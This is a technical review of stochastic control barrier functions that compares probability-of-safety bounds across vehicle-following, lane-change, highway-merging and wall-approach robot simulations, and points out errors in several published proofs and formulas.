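| 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 41% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 m/s | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 2 m/s | 7% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 4 m/s | 0.9% | 54% |

The bounds are loose because they do not depend on the noise strength, so they must hold for both weak and strong noise. The motion in the top row really is cautious, however, because under the nonnegative-drift condition only noise can move the robot closer to the wall.

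### A one-dimensional comparison

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference in force with the system dx = (x + u)dt + σ dW, where the safe set is x < 1. The system pushes itself toward the boundary, so u must be negative near it. With h = 1 − x and B = 1/h, the reciprocal condition (drift of B ≤ h) becomes

u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h.

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues left out the factor of one half in the noise term and printed 2σ²/h. The published version has the correct term. The error doubles the extra force needed near the boundary but does not affect their conclusion that this force has no upper limit.

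The table gives the largest control that each condition allows when σ = 0.2.

| State x | Reciprocal | Zeroing, k = 1 | Nonnegative drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −1.30 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 | −4.99 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

The reciprocal condition is severe only near the boundary. The nonnegative-drift condition applies everywhere, but between x = 0 and the boundary it never requires a control stronger than −1.

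### Following a slower car

The cruise-control test uses a car of 1,650 kg travelling at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The follower's target speed is 22 m/s. The barrier function is

h = gap − τ × follower's speed,

where τ is the minimum headway in seconds. Noise acts on both the gap and the follower's speed, and is strong enough to shift the speed by about 1 m/s in the first second. At every step, a quadratic program looks for a small control force that moves the car toward its target speed. The barrier constraint is strict, while the speed target may give way.

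The drift of h is the leader's speed minus the follower's speed, minus τ times the follower's acceleration. To keep this drift nonnegative, the follower must brake at a rate of at least the closing speed divided by τ. If τ is 2 seconds, it must brake at 4 m/s² from the start, even though it is 150 m behind the leader. On average it then settles about 134 m behind, although the headway rule alone would let it come within 20 m. Under the zeroing condition with k = 0.1, the follower could still accelerate at 1.7 m/s² at the start.

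Wang and colleagues ran the nonnegative-drift filter and the reciprocal filter 20 times each, first with unlimited braking and then with the braking force limited to half the car's weight.

| Braking | Reciprocal filter: safe runs | Nonnegative-drift filter: safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 90% (18 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Limited | 25% (5 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |

The reciprocal filter lets the car come close to the boundary and then brakes very hard. Its peak force in the simulation was about 2.6 times the car's weight, far more than ordinary tyres can supply, while the nonnegative-drift filter's was at most 0.6 times. When the force was limited, most of the reciprocal filter's runs failed. The nonnegative-drift filter brakes early, so the limit made only one of its runs fail.

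With only 20 runs, a gap as wide as 18 against 14 would arise by chance about one time in four even if the filters were equally safe, so the first row does not establish which is safer. A gap as wide as the one in the second row would arise by chance about one time in 40.

The theorem that the reciprocal filter is safe with probability one assumes that the control responds continuously. The simulation updated the control every 0.0005 seconds, so the filter's two failures do not contradict the theorem. With τ = 2, noise typically moves h by 5 cm in one step, so a car with h below 5 cm can cross the boundary before the next update. The caption to the published results attributes the 90 percent figure to numerical error.

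The 70 percent of runs that stayed safe is also consistent with the h₀/M bound, because the gap can grow without limit, so h has no maximum and the bound guarantees nothing. The result is still puzzling, because h starts at 114 m when τ = 2. With the printed noise strengths, and if the gap did not shrink on average, it would take about 40 minutes for 30 percent of runs to fail. Either the runs were very long or the simulated car did not match the printed equations.

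The 2023 paper includes another cruise-control test, with a minimum gap of 10 m and a starting gap of 15 m. The nonnegative-drift filter was safe in 83 percent of 1,000 runs when it used the true model, and in 78 percent when it used a model learned from data. Wang and colleagues again found no largest value of h, so they had no bound to compare with these figures.

### When the control acts only through higher derivatives

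The headway rule contains the follower's speed, so braking changes the drift of h immediately. If the rule requires only that the gap exceed 10 m, the drift of h is the difference between the two speeds, which does not include the brake force. The filter therefore cannot meet a constraint on that drift by changing the brake force. The usual remedy is to build a chain of functions, each from the drift of the one before, until the control appears.

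Clark builds the chain from the zeroing condition, so each new function is the sum of the previous function and its drift. The claim that this chain gives safety with probability one depends on the refuted theorem. Sarkar, Ghose and Theodorou (2020), in *High-Relative Degree Stochastic Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use the reciprocal condition at every level. If the last function stays positive with probability one, the reciprocal condition holds for the function before it, which therefore also stays positive with probability one, and so on down to h. This again requires unlimited force. They applied the method to a simulated car steering around obstacles and to a two-link pendulum with elastic actuators, which needs a chain of four levels.

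Wang and colleagues use plain drifts. For a car with a minimum gap, let b be the drift of h, with starting value b₀ and largest value M_b. The filter keeps the drift of b nonnegative, and the paper states that

probability of staying safe forever ≥ (h₀/M)·(b₀/M_b).

The second factor is the nonnegative-drift bound on the chance that b stays positive. While b is positive, h does not fall on average, so the proof takes h₀/M as a lower bound on the chance that h stays positive, given that b always does. That step conditions on the whole future of b. Selecting the runs in which b never reaches zero also selects their noise, which may then no longer average zero. If the same noise acts on both b and h, those may be the runs in which h falls.

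A single coin toss shows the problem when b and h both start at half their maximum values. Heads sends h to its maximum and b to zero, and tails does the reverse, so the expected value of each stays the same. Tails takes the agent out of the safe set immediately. After heads, b can fall below zero and stay there, and h then declines until the agent leaves the safe set. The chance of staying safe permanently can therefore be zero, even though the product of the two starting fractions is 25 percent.

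Adding the failure probabilities avoids the conditioning. For the agent to leave, either b must reach zero at some time, or h must reach zero while b is still positive. These have probabilities of at most 1 − b₀/M_b and 1 − h₀/M, so

probability of staying safe ≥ h₀/M + b₀/M_b − 1.

This bound is nearly as good as the product when both ratios are high. If each is 0.9, the bound is 80 percent and the product is 81 percent. If each is 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing, which agrees with the coin toss example.

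Both formulas assume that the filter can always satisfy its constraint, but it cannot do so forever if h has a maximum value M. If b starts at b₀ > 0 and never falls on average, h must rise on average by at least b₀ per second, so it would eventually have to exceed M.

### A robot in a circle

The differential-drive simulation in the same paper is a case of this. A robot moves at a constant 2 m/s inside a circle of radius 3 m, and the filter controls only how fast it turns. With h = 9 − x² − y², the turning rate first appears in the drift of the drift. Working out the constraint gives

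turning rate ≥ 2/p,

where p is the distance from the centre of the circle to the robot's line of travel, and the turn must be toward the centre. A robot pointing straight at the centre has p = 0, and no turning rate is enough.

The robot can reach that position quickly. Suppose there is no noise, and it starts 2 m from the centre, closing on it at 1 m/s. If it turns exactly as fast as the constraint requires, then after 0.75 seconds it is 1 m from the centre and pointing straight at it.

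Wang and colleagues compared their nonnegative-drift filter with a two-stage zeroing filter. They used 1,000 runs from random starts at each noise level up to 0.2, then 500 runs from each of ten starts at a noise level of 0.2. Their filter was safer at the different noise levels and better overall across the ten starts. But the zeroing filter becomes the nonnegative-drift filter when both its gains are zero, so the test compares two settings of one method, and lowering the gains would bring the results closer together.

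### Limited force under noise

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, build the force limit into the controller. It follows their probability-one condition until the required retreat speed reaches the robot's top speed U, and closer to the wall it retreats at U. If this full-speed band has width μ, their bound on the probability of safety is

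1 − e^(−2Uμ/σ²).

In their example, U = 1, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, which makes the band about 1 cm wide and the bound 86.2 percent. Like their transient-safety bound, this bound covers only one visit to the band, although they state it as a guarantee for all time from any starting point outside the band. The main controller in their simulation always pushes toward the wall, so the robot keeps returning. With these numbers, it hits the wall after about 40 seconds on average.

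Doubling the robot's top speed U leaves the bound near 86.5 percent, because the controller then starts the full-speed retreat closer to the wall, which roughly halves μ. Starting the retreat earlier does help, and with a band of 2.3 cm the chance of surviving one visit is at least 99 percent. Nishimura and Hoshino suggest designing for stronger noise than the robot will meet. If the true noise is half the design value, the bound for one visit rises from 86.2 to 99.96 percent, but the robot hovers about 10 cm from the wall when 5 cm would have satisfied the original condition.

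For more complicated machines, finding a suitable h is difficult. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes checking a barrier function under tight control limits as notoriously challenging, even without noise. Some recent work on noisy systems therefore aims only for safety over a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) searches for a controller that stays within given control limits and keeps the exit probability within a permitted level. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) searches for the barrier function and the controller together. Its guarantee is a discrete-time version of the exit bound B₀ + bT. If B starts no higher than η and rises by at most β per step on average, the probability of N safe steps is at least 1 − (η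 + βN). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this lower bound is 94 percent for 50 steps and 89 percent for 100.

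## Highway lane changes and merging with a fixed risk of collision

The designer of a self-driving car usually starts with a permitted total risk ε, such as a 10 percent chance of a collision within the next second, and has to find a constraint on speed and steering that keeps the risk within that limit. This reverses the order used so far, in which the probability of safety was derived from a given constraint. Yaghoubi, Majd and colleagues, in *Risk-bounded Control using Stochastic Barrier Functions*, find such a constraint for a car that changes lanes in dense traffic.

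### From a permitted risk to a constraint

For each nearby car they use a function B = e^(−ch), where h measures the gap and the constant c sets how steeply B falls as the gap grows. B is close to zero when the cars are far apart and reaches 1 when they collide. The constraint is the one that Santoyo and colleagues use:

drift of B ≤ −aB + b.

Their exit bound for b no larger than a is 1 − (1 − B₀)·e^(−bT), with B₀ now the present value of B. Setting it equal to ε and solving for b gives a ceiling:

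b ≤ (1/T)·ln((1 − B₀)/(1 − ε)).

The safety filter therefore represents the permitted risk as a limit on b. Yaghoubi and colleagues fix a and use the quadratic program to solve for b and the controls together. They also penalise large values of b so that the car avoids unnecessary risks.

Santoyo and colleagues give another bound for the case where b is larger than a, and later papers repeat it. Its printed exponent is bT, but it should be aT. The printed bound is still true but can be very weak. With B₀ = 0.05, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and T = 1 second, the printed bound is 99.7 percent and the corrected bound is 15 percent.

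### A lane change among 15 cars

The simulated car starts in the rightmost lane and has to reach the leftmost one through traffic of 15 other cars. Its top speed is 2 simulation units per second. The other cars stay in their lanes and average 1.5 units per second, and Brownian noise typically shifts each of them by 0.2 units in a second. Two cars collide when their centres come within 0.5 units of each other. The permitted risk is 10 percent per car over a horizon of 1 second, with c = 5 and a = 1. The function h is the squared distance between the two centres minus the squared collision distance.

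Turning the wheel does not immediately change the distance to another car, so the steering would not appear in the constraint. Yaghoubi and colleagues therefore control a point 0.01 units in front of the car's centre, because that point moves as soon as the car turns, and widen the collision distance by 0.01 to compensate. A second constraint requires the car to move toward the target lane, but the program may relax it for a penalty.

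The table shows what the risk constraint permits when another car is directly ahead.

| Distance between centres | B₀ | Largest b | Fastest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 0.103 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.097 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 0.080 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.039 | Must back away at 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 15% | None | No solution |

The car can close on the one ahead at no more than 0.5 units per second, so the filter begins to act only when they are about 1.1 units apart. In the one run that Yaghoubi and colleagues show, the manoeuvre lasted about 16 seconds and the calculated risk never exceeded 10 percent. When reaching the target lane conflicted with the risk limit, the car steered away from that lane and tried again later. They report that the car could not complete the task if they allowed no risk. One run is too few to estimate a collision rate and compare it with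 the 10 percent figure.

The 10 percent bound also applies to one second at a time rather than the whole manoeuvre, because the one-second window restarts at every step. A car that ran the full 10 percent risk of hitting one neighbour in each of 16 successive seconds would have an 81 percent chance of hitting it. The bound also does not cover the chance of reaching the target lane. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target within T seconds without first leaving the safe set, which is closer to what a lane change requires. Earlier conditions of this kind needed bounded auxiliary functions, which ruled out ordinary polynomials on unbounded sets such as an open road.

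The guarantee also has a gap, because the theorem assumes that the program finds a solution at every state the car visits. Once B exceeds 10 percent, which happens when the centres are less than about 0.85 units apart, no value of b is small enough to give a solution. Every path that ends in a collision passes through that region. Yaghoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have no solution and that a backup controller must then take over, so the actual collision risk depends on a controller that their theorem does not cover.

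### A starting position that uses up the risk

The older bound never falls below B₀, however short the horizon. Yaghoubi and colleagues trace this to Kushner's proof, which uses only the average starting value of B. An agent that starts exactly at B = 0.5 has the same average as one that is already unsafe with probability one half and otherwise starts at B = 0. The second agent's true risk is 50 percent even at time zero, so the proof cannot give a bound below 50 percent for either agent.

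Like the zeroing bound, it also ignores the strength of the noise. If the lane-changing car held its distance at 0.85 units for a second, the true chance of contact would be about 8 percent, so the bound of 10 percent is fairly tight. With a tenth of the noise, contact would be almost impossible, but the program would still become infeasible at 0.85 units unless the designer chose a steeper B.

Black, Fainekos and colleagues (2023) start from this weakness in *Safety Under Uncertainty*. They simulate a robot that must stay inside a circle of radius 1 m while its main controller drives it toward a goal outside. B is the squared distance from the centre, and the robot starts at B₀ = 0.5. It never left the circle in 100,000 one-second runs under the older constraint, with bounds of 50.5 percent and 99 percent.

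### Deriving the level-crossing bound

Their alternative, the risk-aware control barrier function, splits the change in B into two parts:

B(t) = B₀ + D(t) + S(t).

Here D is the total drift of B since the start, which the controller can influence, and S is the accumulated noise. The system can leave the safe set only if B reaches 1. If the controller keeps D below a limit L, the noise must raise B by at least 1 − B₀ − L for that to happen.

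The chance of such a rise comes from the theory of level crossings, which studies how often a random process reaches a given value. A Brownian path reaches a level ℓ > 0 within T seconds with probability 2(1 − Φ(ℓ/√T)), by the same doubling argument as for the wall robot. Let η be the greatest strength that the noise in B has anywhere in the safe set. Then

exit probability ≤ 2(1 − Φ((1 − B₀ − L)/(η√T))).

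Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives the allowance:

L = 1 − B₀ − zη√T,

where z is 1.64 for a risk of 10 percent and 2.58 for 1 percent. The last step is to keep D below L. Since D has no noise of its own, an ordinary noise-free barrier constraint is enough:

drift of B ≤ k(L − D).

The filter must keep a running total of D. It does not use S directly, so a robot that noise has pushed close to the boundary does not have to move away if it has drift allowance left.

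Two steps in the published proof are wrong. Black and colleagues write the accumulated noise as η√t·W(t), which has variance η²t², but the variance should be η²t. As a result, their margin grows in proportion to the horizon T when it should grow with √T. The margin is too wide for horizons longer than one second and too narrow for shorter ones, and it changes if the designer measures time in minutes instead of seconds. *Risk-Aware Fixed-Time Stabilization of Stochastic Systems under Measurement Uncertainty* (Black, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) uses the correct √T in a related method for reaching a goal within a set time.

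Both papers also treat S as normally distributed, which is generally false when the noise in B depends on the state. The bound still holds. By a theorem of Dambis, Dubins and Schwarz, S is a standard Brownian motion run on a different clock, which here advances by at most η² per second. S is therefore no more likely to reach a given level by a given time than Brownian motion of constant strength η.

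The table compares the two bounds over one second when B has no upward drift, which is the best case for each.

| B₀ | Older bound | Level crossing, η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | Below 0.0001% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% | Below 0.0001% | 32% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 32% | 84% | 92% |

The new bound is far better than the older one when the noise is weak, but worse when the noise is strong. For B₀ = 0.5, the two bounds are equal at η = 0.74.

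Black and colleagues present the improvement as the result of leaving supermartingales behind, but most of it is available without doing so. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, point out that the older bounds depend on the start through a linear function of h, and that a suitable nonlinear function can give tighter ones. In the case above, applying the inequality of Ville and Doob to an exponential of B gives

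exit probability ≤ e^(−(1 − B₀)²/(2η²T)).

For B₀ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this is 0.0004 percent, compared with 0.00006 percent from level crossings and 50 percent from the linear version. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) also has a finite-time bound in which a large initial margin reduces the risk exponentially.

A related approach, set erosion, works on the whole state instead of on B. The designer shrinks the safe set by a margin and keeps the noise-free path inside the smaller set. If the margin covers the likely distance between the noisy and noise-free paths, the noisy path stays inside the original set with the required probability. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, apply this in discrete time and report much tighter bounds than earlier barrier methods gave. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under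 Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) uses it to plan continuous-time paths, with a margin that grows only like √(log(1/ε)). The level-crossing margin zη√T behaves similarly. Cutting the permitted risk from 1 percent to 0.01 percent widens it by only half, so a much stricter safety requirement need not take up much more room.

### The robot near its boundary

Black and colleagues ran their own filter on the same robot. With a horizon of one second, √T equals T, so the error in the margin does not affect these results.

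| Constraint | Proved exit probability, at most | Runs that left the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Older, a = 0.1, b = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Older, a = 10, b = 4 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Risk-aware | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| Risk-aware | 1% | 0.01% |

At a permitted risk of 1 percent, the risk-aware filter let the robot go closer to the boundary than the older filter did at 50.5 percent. According to the formula for L with η = 0.006, drift alone may take the robot to within 8 mm of the boundary at 1 percent and to within 2 mm at 50.5 percent.

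The comparison favours the new method. The older constraint forces B to fall on average whenever B exceeds b/a, which is 0.1 in one setting and 0.4 in the other, so both settings make the robot retreat from its start at 0.5, however much risk the bound nominally permits. With a = 0 and b = 0.49, the older bound would also have been 99 percent, but B could have risen to 0.99 within the second.

The noise is very weak. Black and colleagues describe it as 30 percent of the maximum control input, but they multiply that figure by the time step of 0.001 seconds. As a result, the noise typically moves the robot 3 mm in a second, while the robot can travel 10 m in that time. The level-crossing bound has its greatest advantage when the noise is this weak.

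### Merging onto a highway

In the merging study, a car on a ramp joins a two-lane highway with ten other cars, placed 15 m apart. Traffic starts at 29 to 31 m/s and the merging car at 24 to 26 m/s. Its start is timed so that its main controller would drive it into one particular car. The merging car can accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s². The other drivers follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, with randomly chosen following distances of 0.25 to 0.75 seconds. Each run lasts 4 seconds.

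The noise in B is stronger near a collision, so using its largest value everywhere would waste much of the margin. Black and colleagues therefore divide the safe set into five layers. A collision requires crossing all five, so they multiply the permitted crossing probabilities. For each highway car, these are 5, 15, 40, 50 and 60 percent, which multiply to 0.09 percent. Ten cars therefore contribute 0.9 percent to the total risk, and the risk of leaving the road adds almost nothing.

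| Permitted risk | Safe merges in 1,000 runs | Position relative to the conflicting car |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | Always behind |
| 12% | 914 | Behind in 75% of safe merges, ahead in 25% |

Both results are consistent with the permitted risk. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Lowering the risk meant that the car never took the gap in front. Black and colleagues do not report how long the merges took or test another filter on the same traffic, so the study does not show how much time the method saves or adds.

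The margin is twice as wide as necessary here because the formula uses T, which is 4 seconds, instead of √T. With the published noise strengths, the smallest collision risk that the formula can certify for one highway car is about 2 in 10,000. With √T it would be about 1 in 100 billion, and the reliability of such a claim would then be limited by the accuracy of the traffic model.

### Where real traffic departs from the model

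Brownian noise consists of independent random movements that partly cancel, whereas a driver who brakes usually keeps braking. Real drivers often slow down by a third, but in the lane-change simulation this is unlikely to happen even for one second. A car that slows from 1.5 to 1 unit per second is 0.5 units behind its expected position after one second, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the model gives a shortfall at least that large a probability of 0.6 percent. After four seconds the car is 2 units behind, or five standard deviations, and the probability is about 3 in 10 million.

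The level-crossing bound can also fail when B changes suddenly, because it assumes that B moves continuously. The older bound makes an assumption only about B's average behaviour. Suppose B₀ = 0.5 and the noise has the same variance over one second as in the η = 0.1 column of the table, but is concentrated in rare jumps. The exit probability can then be as high as 3.8 percent, although the level-crossing bound is below 0.0001 percent. The older bound of 50 percent still holds. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the more realistic case in which the designer does not know the noise distribution.

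The method also needs η in advance. Black and colleagues estimated it as the largest value in 1,000 simulated merges. This is not a proven maximum, and it depends on the same driver model used in the test. Their filter also assumes that every car's position and speed are known exactly.

Even a correct noise model does not help if the car cannot obey the constraint. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) use the older bound of Santoyo and colleagues and test four choices of the barrier function B. One agent can only speed up or slow down along its path, and another crosses that path at constant speed without reacting. The parameters should keep the collision risk below 25 percent.

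| What B measures | Safe, of 1,000 runs | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which a pursuer at full effort could hit the agent | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Whether the agents are heading toward each other (collision cone) | 97.6% | 6.0% |
| Whether the present velocities lead to a collision (velocity obstacle) | 78.3% | 4.3% |
| Predicted future distance, as in the merging study | 62.4% | 59.0% |

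The function from the merging study fell well short of the nominal 75 percent. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues conclude that the agent could not always satisfy the constraint. The noise was strong, typically shifting the agent by half its diameter in a second. The collision-cone function was the safest, but it almost always kept the agent from reaching its goal. With the time-to-collision function, which had the same nominal risk and form of constraint, the agent was nearly as safe and reached its goal ten times as often.

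They also give a guarantee for the backup controller, which Yaghoubi and colleagues did not. B now reaches 1 some time before a collision would occur, and the backup manoeuvre then takes over. If it restores a safe distance with probability p, they multiply the original collision bound by 1 − p. A backup that works nine times in ten would cut a 25 percent bound to 2.5 percent. However, their proof allows for only one emergency per horizon, although the controller can return to normal driving and trigger the backup again. Over three emergencies, the same backup would have up to a 27 percent chance of failing at least once.

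## A robot approaching a wall: steering by the exit probability itself

The highway filters keep an upper bound on the collision risk below the permitted level, so they give up speed whenever the bound is loose. For the wall robot this loss can be worked out, because the exit probability has an exact formula. If the robot starts at distance h and approaches at a constant speed v for T seconds, the chance that it touches the wall is

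Φ((vT − h)/(σ√T)) + e^(2vh/σ²)·Φ((−h − vT)/(σ√T)).

The first term is the chance that the robot would be beyond the wall at time T if it could pass through. The second is the chance that it touches the wall before T, but noise carries it back by T. With h = 2 m, σ = 0.2, T = 1 s and v = 1.5 m/s, the terms are 0.62 and 0.10 percent, so the exit probability is about 0.7 percent.

It reaches 1 percent at 1.52 m/s. The table gives the speed that each bound would allow for the same risk.

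| Method | Fastest approach at 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | 1.52 m/s |
| Level crossing | 1.48 m/s |
| Supermartingale, exponential of the noise | 1.39 m/s |
| Supermartingale, square of the noise | 0 m/s |
| Supermartingale, linear in h, with a dock at 4 m | None (50% risk even at rest) |

All three supermartingale rows use the inequality of Ville and Doob and differ only in the function they apply it to. The exponential version slows the robot by 13 cm/s, while the squared version keeps it from moving.

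The formula assumes that the robot moves at a constant speed. Over 10 seconds it allows only 4 cm/s at 1 percent risk, although a robot that slowed down in time could start much faster. To allow that faster start, the controller has to recalculate the risk as the robot moves.

### An equation for the exit probability

For a general system with a fixed controller, let F(x, T) be the probability of staying safe for T seconds from state x. A moment dt later the system is in a slightly different state and has to last another T − dt seconds. F(x, T) is therefore the average of F(new state, T − dt), which gives

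∂F/∂T = drift of F.

F is 1 inside the safe set when T = 0, and 0 on the boundary when T is positive. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation. It has the same form as the equation for smoke that drifts and spreads in wind. For the wall robot, its solution is one minus the formula above.

Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to solve the equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the wall robot needs 100 values. The race-track car has five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), so it needs 10 billion values, or about 80 gigabytes for a single horizon. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ values. For noise-free systems, Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend grid methods when there are few state variables and learned functions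 when there are many.

### A long-run probability as the barrier

Wang, Jing and colleagues put F in the place of h. If ε is the permitted risk over a window of H seconds, their constraint is

drift of F ≥ −k(F − (1 − ε)).

This is the zeroing condition for F − (1 − ε), so an ordinary safety filter can enforce it by checking only one moment ahead. By the paper's theorem, if F starts above 1 − ε, the probability of staying safe from t to t + H is at least 1 − ε at every later time t.

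The theorem concerns only the average of F over all possible runs. Unlike h on a single run, that average has no noise, so the noise-free argument applies to it and keeps it above 1 − ε. This bound is useful because the average of F is itself a probability. The same argument keeps the average of h positive, but many or few robots may have hit the wall when the average distance is 10 cm.

The theorem assumes that the constraint holds at all times, which is impossible on a run that has left the safe set. F is zero outside the set and small movements do not change it, so no control can make it rise. If leaving the set counts as a permanent failure, the constraint gives a weaker result:

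probability of staying safe for t seconds ≥ F₀·e^(−kεt),

where F₀ is the starting value of F. With k = 1, ε = 0.1 and F₀ = 0.9, this is 33 percent after 10 seconds, not 90 percent.

A stricter version avoids the decay by counting the horizon down to a fixed end time and requiring the drift of F to be at least zero. Then 1 − F is a nonnegative supermartingale that reaches 1 if the system exits, so the exit probability over the whole run is at most 1 − F₀. The controller that defines F always satisfies this constraint, because it keeps the average of F constant.

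### What the constraint does to the wall robot

Suppose F = 2Φ(h/σ) − 1, the probability that the robot would not hit the wall in the next second if it stood still. With σ = 0.2, k = 1 and a permitted risk of 1 percent, the constraint gives these velocity limits, where negative values mean motion toward the wall.

| Distance from wall | Zeroing, k = 1 | Constraint on F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −1.00 m/s | No practical limit |
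| 80 cm | −0.80 m/s | −7.0 m/s |
| 70 cm | −0.70 m/s | −0.74 m/s |
| 65 cm | −0.65 m/s | −0.11 m/s |
| 60 cm | −0.60 m/s | +0.14 m/s |
| 50 cm | −0.50 m/s | +0.26 m/s |

If the main controller commands an approach at 2 m/s, the zeroing filter begins to slow the robot 2 m from the wall, while the filter based on F begins at 74 cm. Far from the wall, moving closer hardly changes the risk over the next second, so there is no reason to slow down. Near the wall, the filter based on F is much more restrictive than the zeroing filter and keeps the robot about 63 cm away.

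Braking this late requires good hardware. At 2 m/s and 20 control updates a second, the robot travels 10 cm between updates, which is nearly all the distance it has for stopping.

F also depends on the controller it is calculated for. If that controller keeps driving the robot at the wall at 1.5 m/s for 10 seconds, F is practically zero at 2 m from the wall, even though the robot could easily stop. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) therefore also defines F as the highest probability that any controller could achieve, and approximates it by working backward from the end of the horizon, with a linear program at each step.

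### Estimating the probability

Without a formula or a grid, the controller can estimate F by simulation. Wang, Jing and colleagues use 10,000 simulated paths for each estimate. The computation per path does not grow exponentially as state variables are added, but estimating the probability of a rare accident takes many paths. Estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 10 percent takes around 100 million paths.

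With 10,000 paths and F near 90 percent, the typical error in F is only 0.3 percentage points. But the constraint also uses the slope and curvature of F, which are computed from small differences between estimates at neighbouring states. In the one-dimensional test, the noise strength is 2. If the neighbouring states are 0.1 apart and each estimate uses fresh noise, the typical error in the curvature term is about 1.5 per second, roughly 15 times the fastest rate at which the constraint lets F fall (0.1 per second).

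Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple sampling gives noisy slopes, and suggest using the equation for F to smooth the estimates. The equation can also remove the curvature from the calculation. Under the controller that defines F, the drift of F equals ∂F/∂T, and changing the control adds only a term that depends on the slope.

The theorem assumes that F is exact. By the same reasoning, if the estimated drift is too high by up to e, the average of F can settle e/k below its target. With k = 1 and an error of 0.05 per second, a 90 percent guarantee becomes 85 percent.

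The 2024 paper also estimates F for one controller by weighting simulated paths from another. The weights should average 1, but the printed formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign. For two controllers that differ by 1 unit over 10 seconds, the printed formula gives weights that average about 22,000.

### A test with a trap

The test system starts at x = 3 and must stay above x = 1, while its main controller pulls it toward zero. Wang and colleagues set their constraint to allow a 10 percent risk over 10 seconds and compare it with the zeroing condition and two other one-step-ahead constraints. Each controller takes the riskiest control that its constraint allows. Only the new constraint kept the average of F near 90 percent.

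In a harder version, the control stops working once the state reaches x = 1.5, and the state then sinks to the boundary at x = 1. At 1.5 the state is still safe, but nothing can prevent its exit. The three competing methods all ended with an average F of zero, because their barrier function measures only the distance to x = 1. The new constraint kept the average near 80 percent, short of the 90 percent target. Once a run reaches x = 1.5, no control can satisfy the constraint.

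It is unclear which controller F describes in these tests. The paper defines F by the main controller, but under that controller the chance of lasting 10 seconds from x = 3 is below 1 percent, and the theorem requires the starting chance to be above 90 percent. The reported results also do not show how much speed the constraint saves. If the controller behind F is fixed, the simulations can all run in advance, and the filter is then about as fast as an ordinary one.

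### A tighter bound from the variance

Jang and Kim, in *Upper Bound on Escape Probability for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, avoid simulation altogether. They keep the supermartingale method but add the variance of the noise, which the older linear bounds ignore. In discrete time they require that

average next value of h ≥ αh + b,

where α is the fraction of h that must remain after one step and b is a constant push away from the boundary. They also scale h so that noise changes it by at most one standard deviation of 1 per step.

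Their proof uses the squared distance between h and a reference level r. To leave the safe set, h must fall to zero, so this squared distance must reach r². The noise adds at most 1 to its average in each step. If h starts at r or higher, and r is no higher than the level b/(1 − α) toward which the condition pushes h, then

probability of K safe steps ≥ (1 − 1/r²)^K.

A robot whose reference level is 10 standard deviations from the boundary therefore has a risk of at most 1 percent per step. The designer can choose a higher r to reduce the risk per step, but this lowers the starting factor.

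Jang and Kim test the bound on a system that starts at h = 5. At each step, h becomes 0.9h + 0.5 and then moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. The older bound applies only if h has a maximum, so they cap h at 10 for that bound. The results after 10 steps are as follows.

| Method | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Older bound | At least 23% |
| Jang and Kim, best r | At least 72% |
| Exact count of the possible paths | 98% |

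The bound takes very little computation because r is the only unknown to search over. It also works on unbounded safe sets, such as the open space around an obstacle.

The printed theorem wrongly replaces 1 − 1/r² with α whenever α is larger, which the proof does not support. For example, with α = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a start at r = 1.25, the printed bound gives at least a 90 percent chance of staying in the safe set for one step. But noise that is −1.63 with probability 27 percent and +0.61 otherwise has mean zero and variance 1, as the theorem requires, and takes the system out of the safe set 27 percent of the time. The mistake does not affect the results in the table, where r is larger.

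Jang and Kim use a continuous-time system that returns toward x = 1 and must stay above zero. With σ = 0.1, their bound on the exit probability is about 1 percent after one second. Yaghoubi and colleagues' bound, using the function e^(−x), cannot fall below its starting value of 37 percent. The true risk is practically zero because the boundary is 14 standard deviations away.

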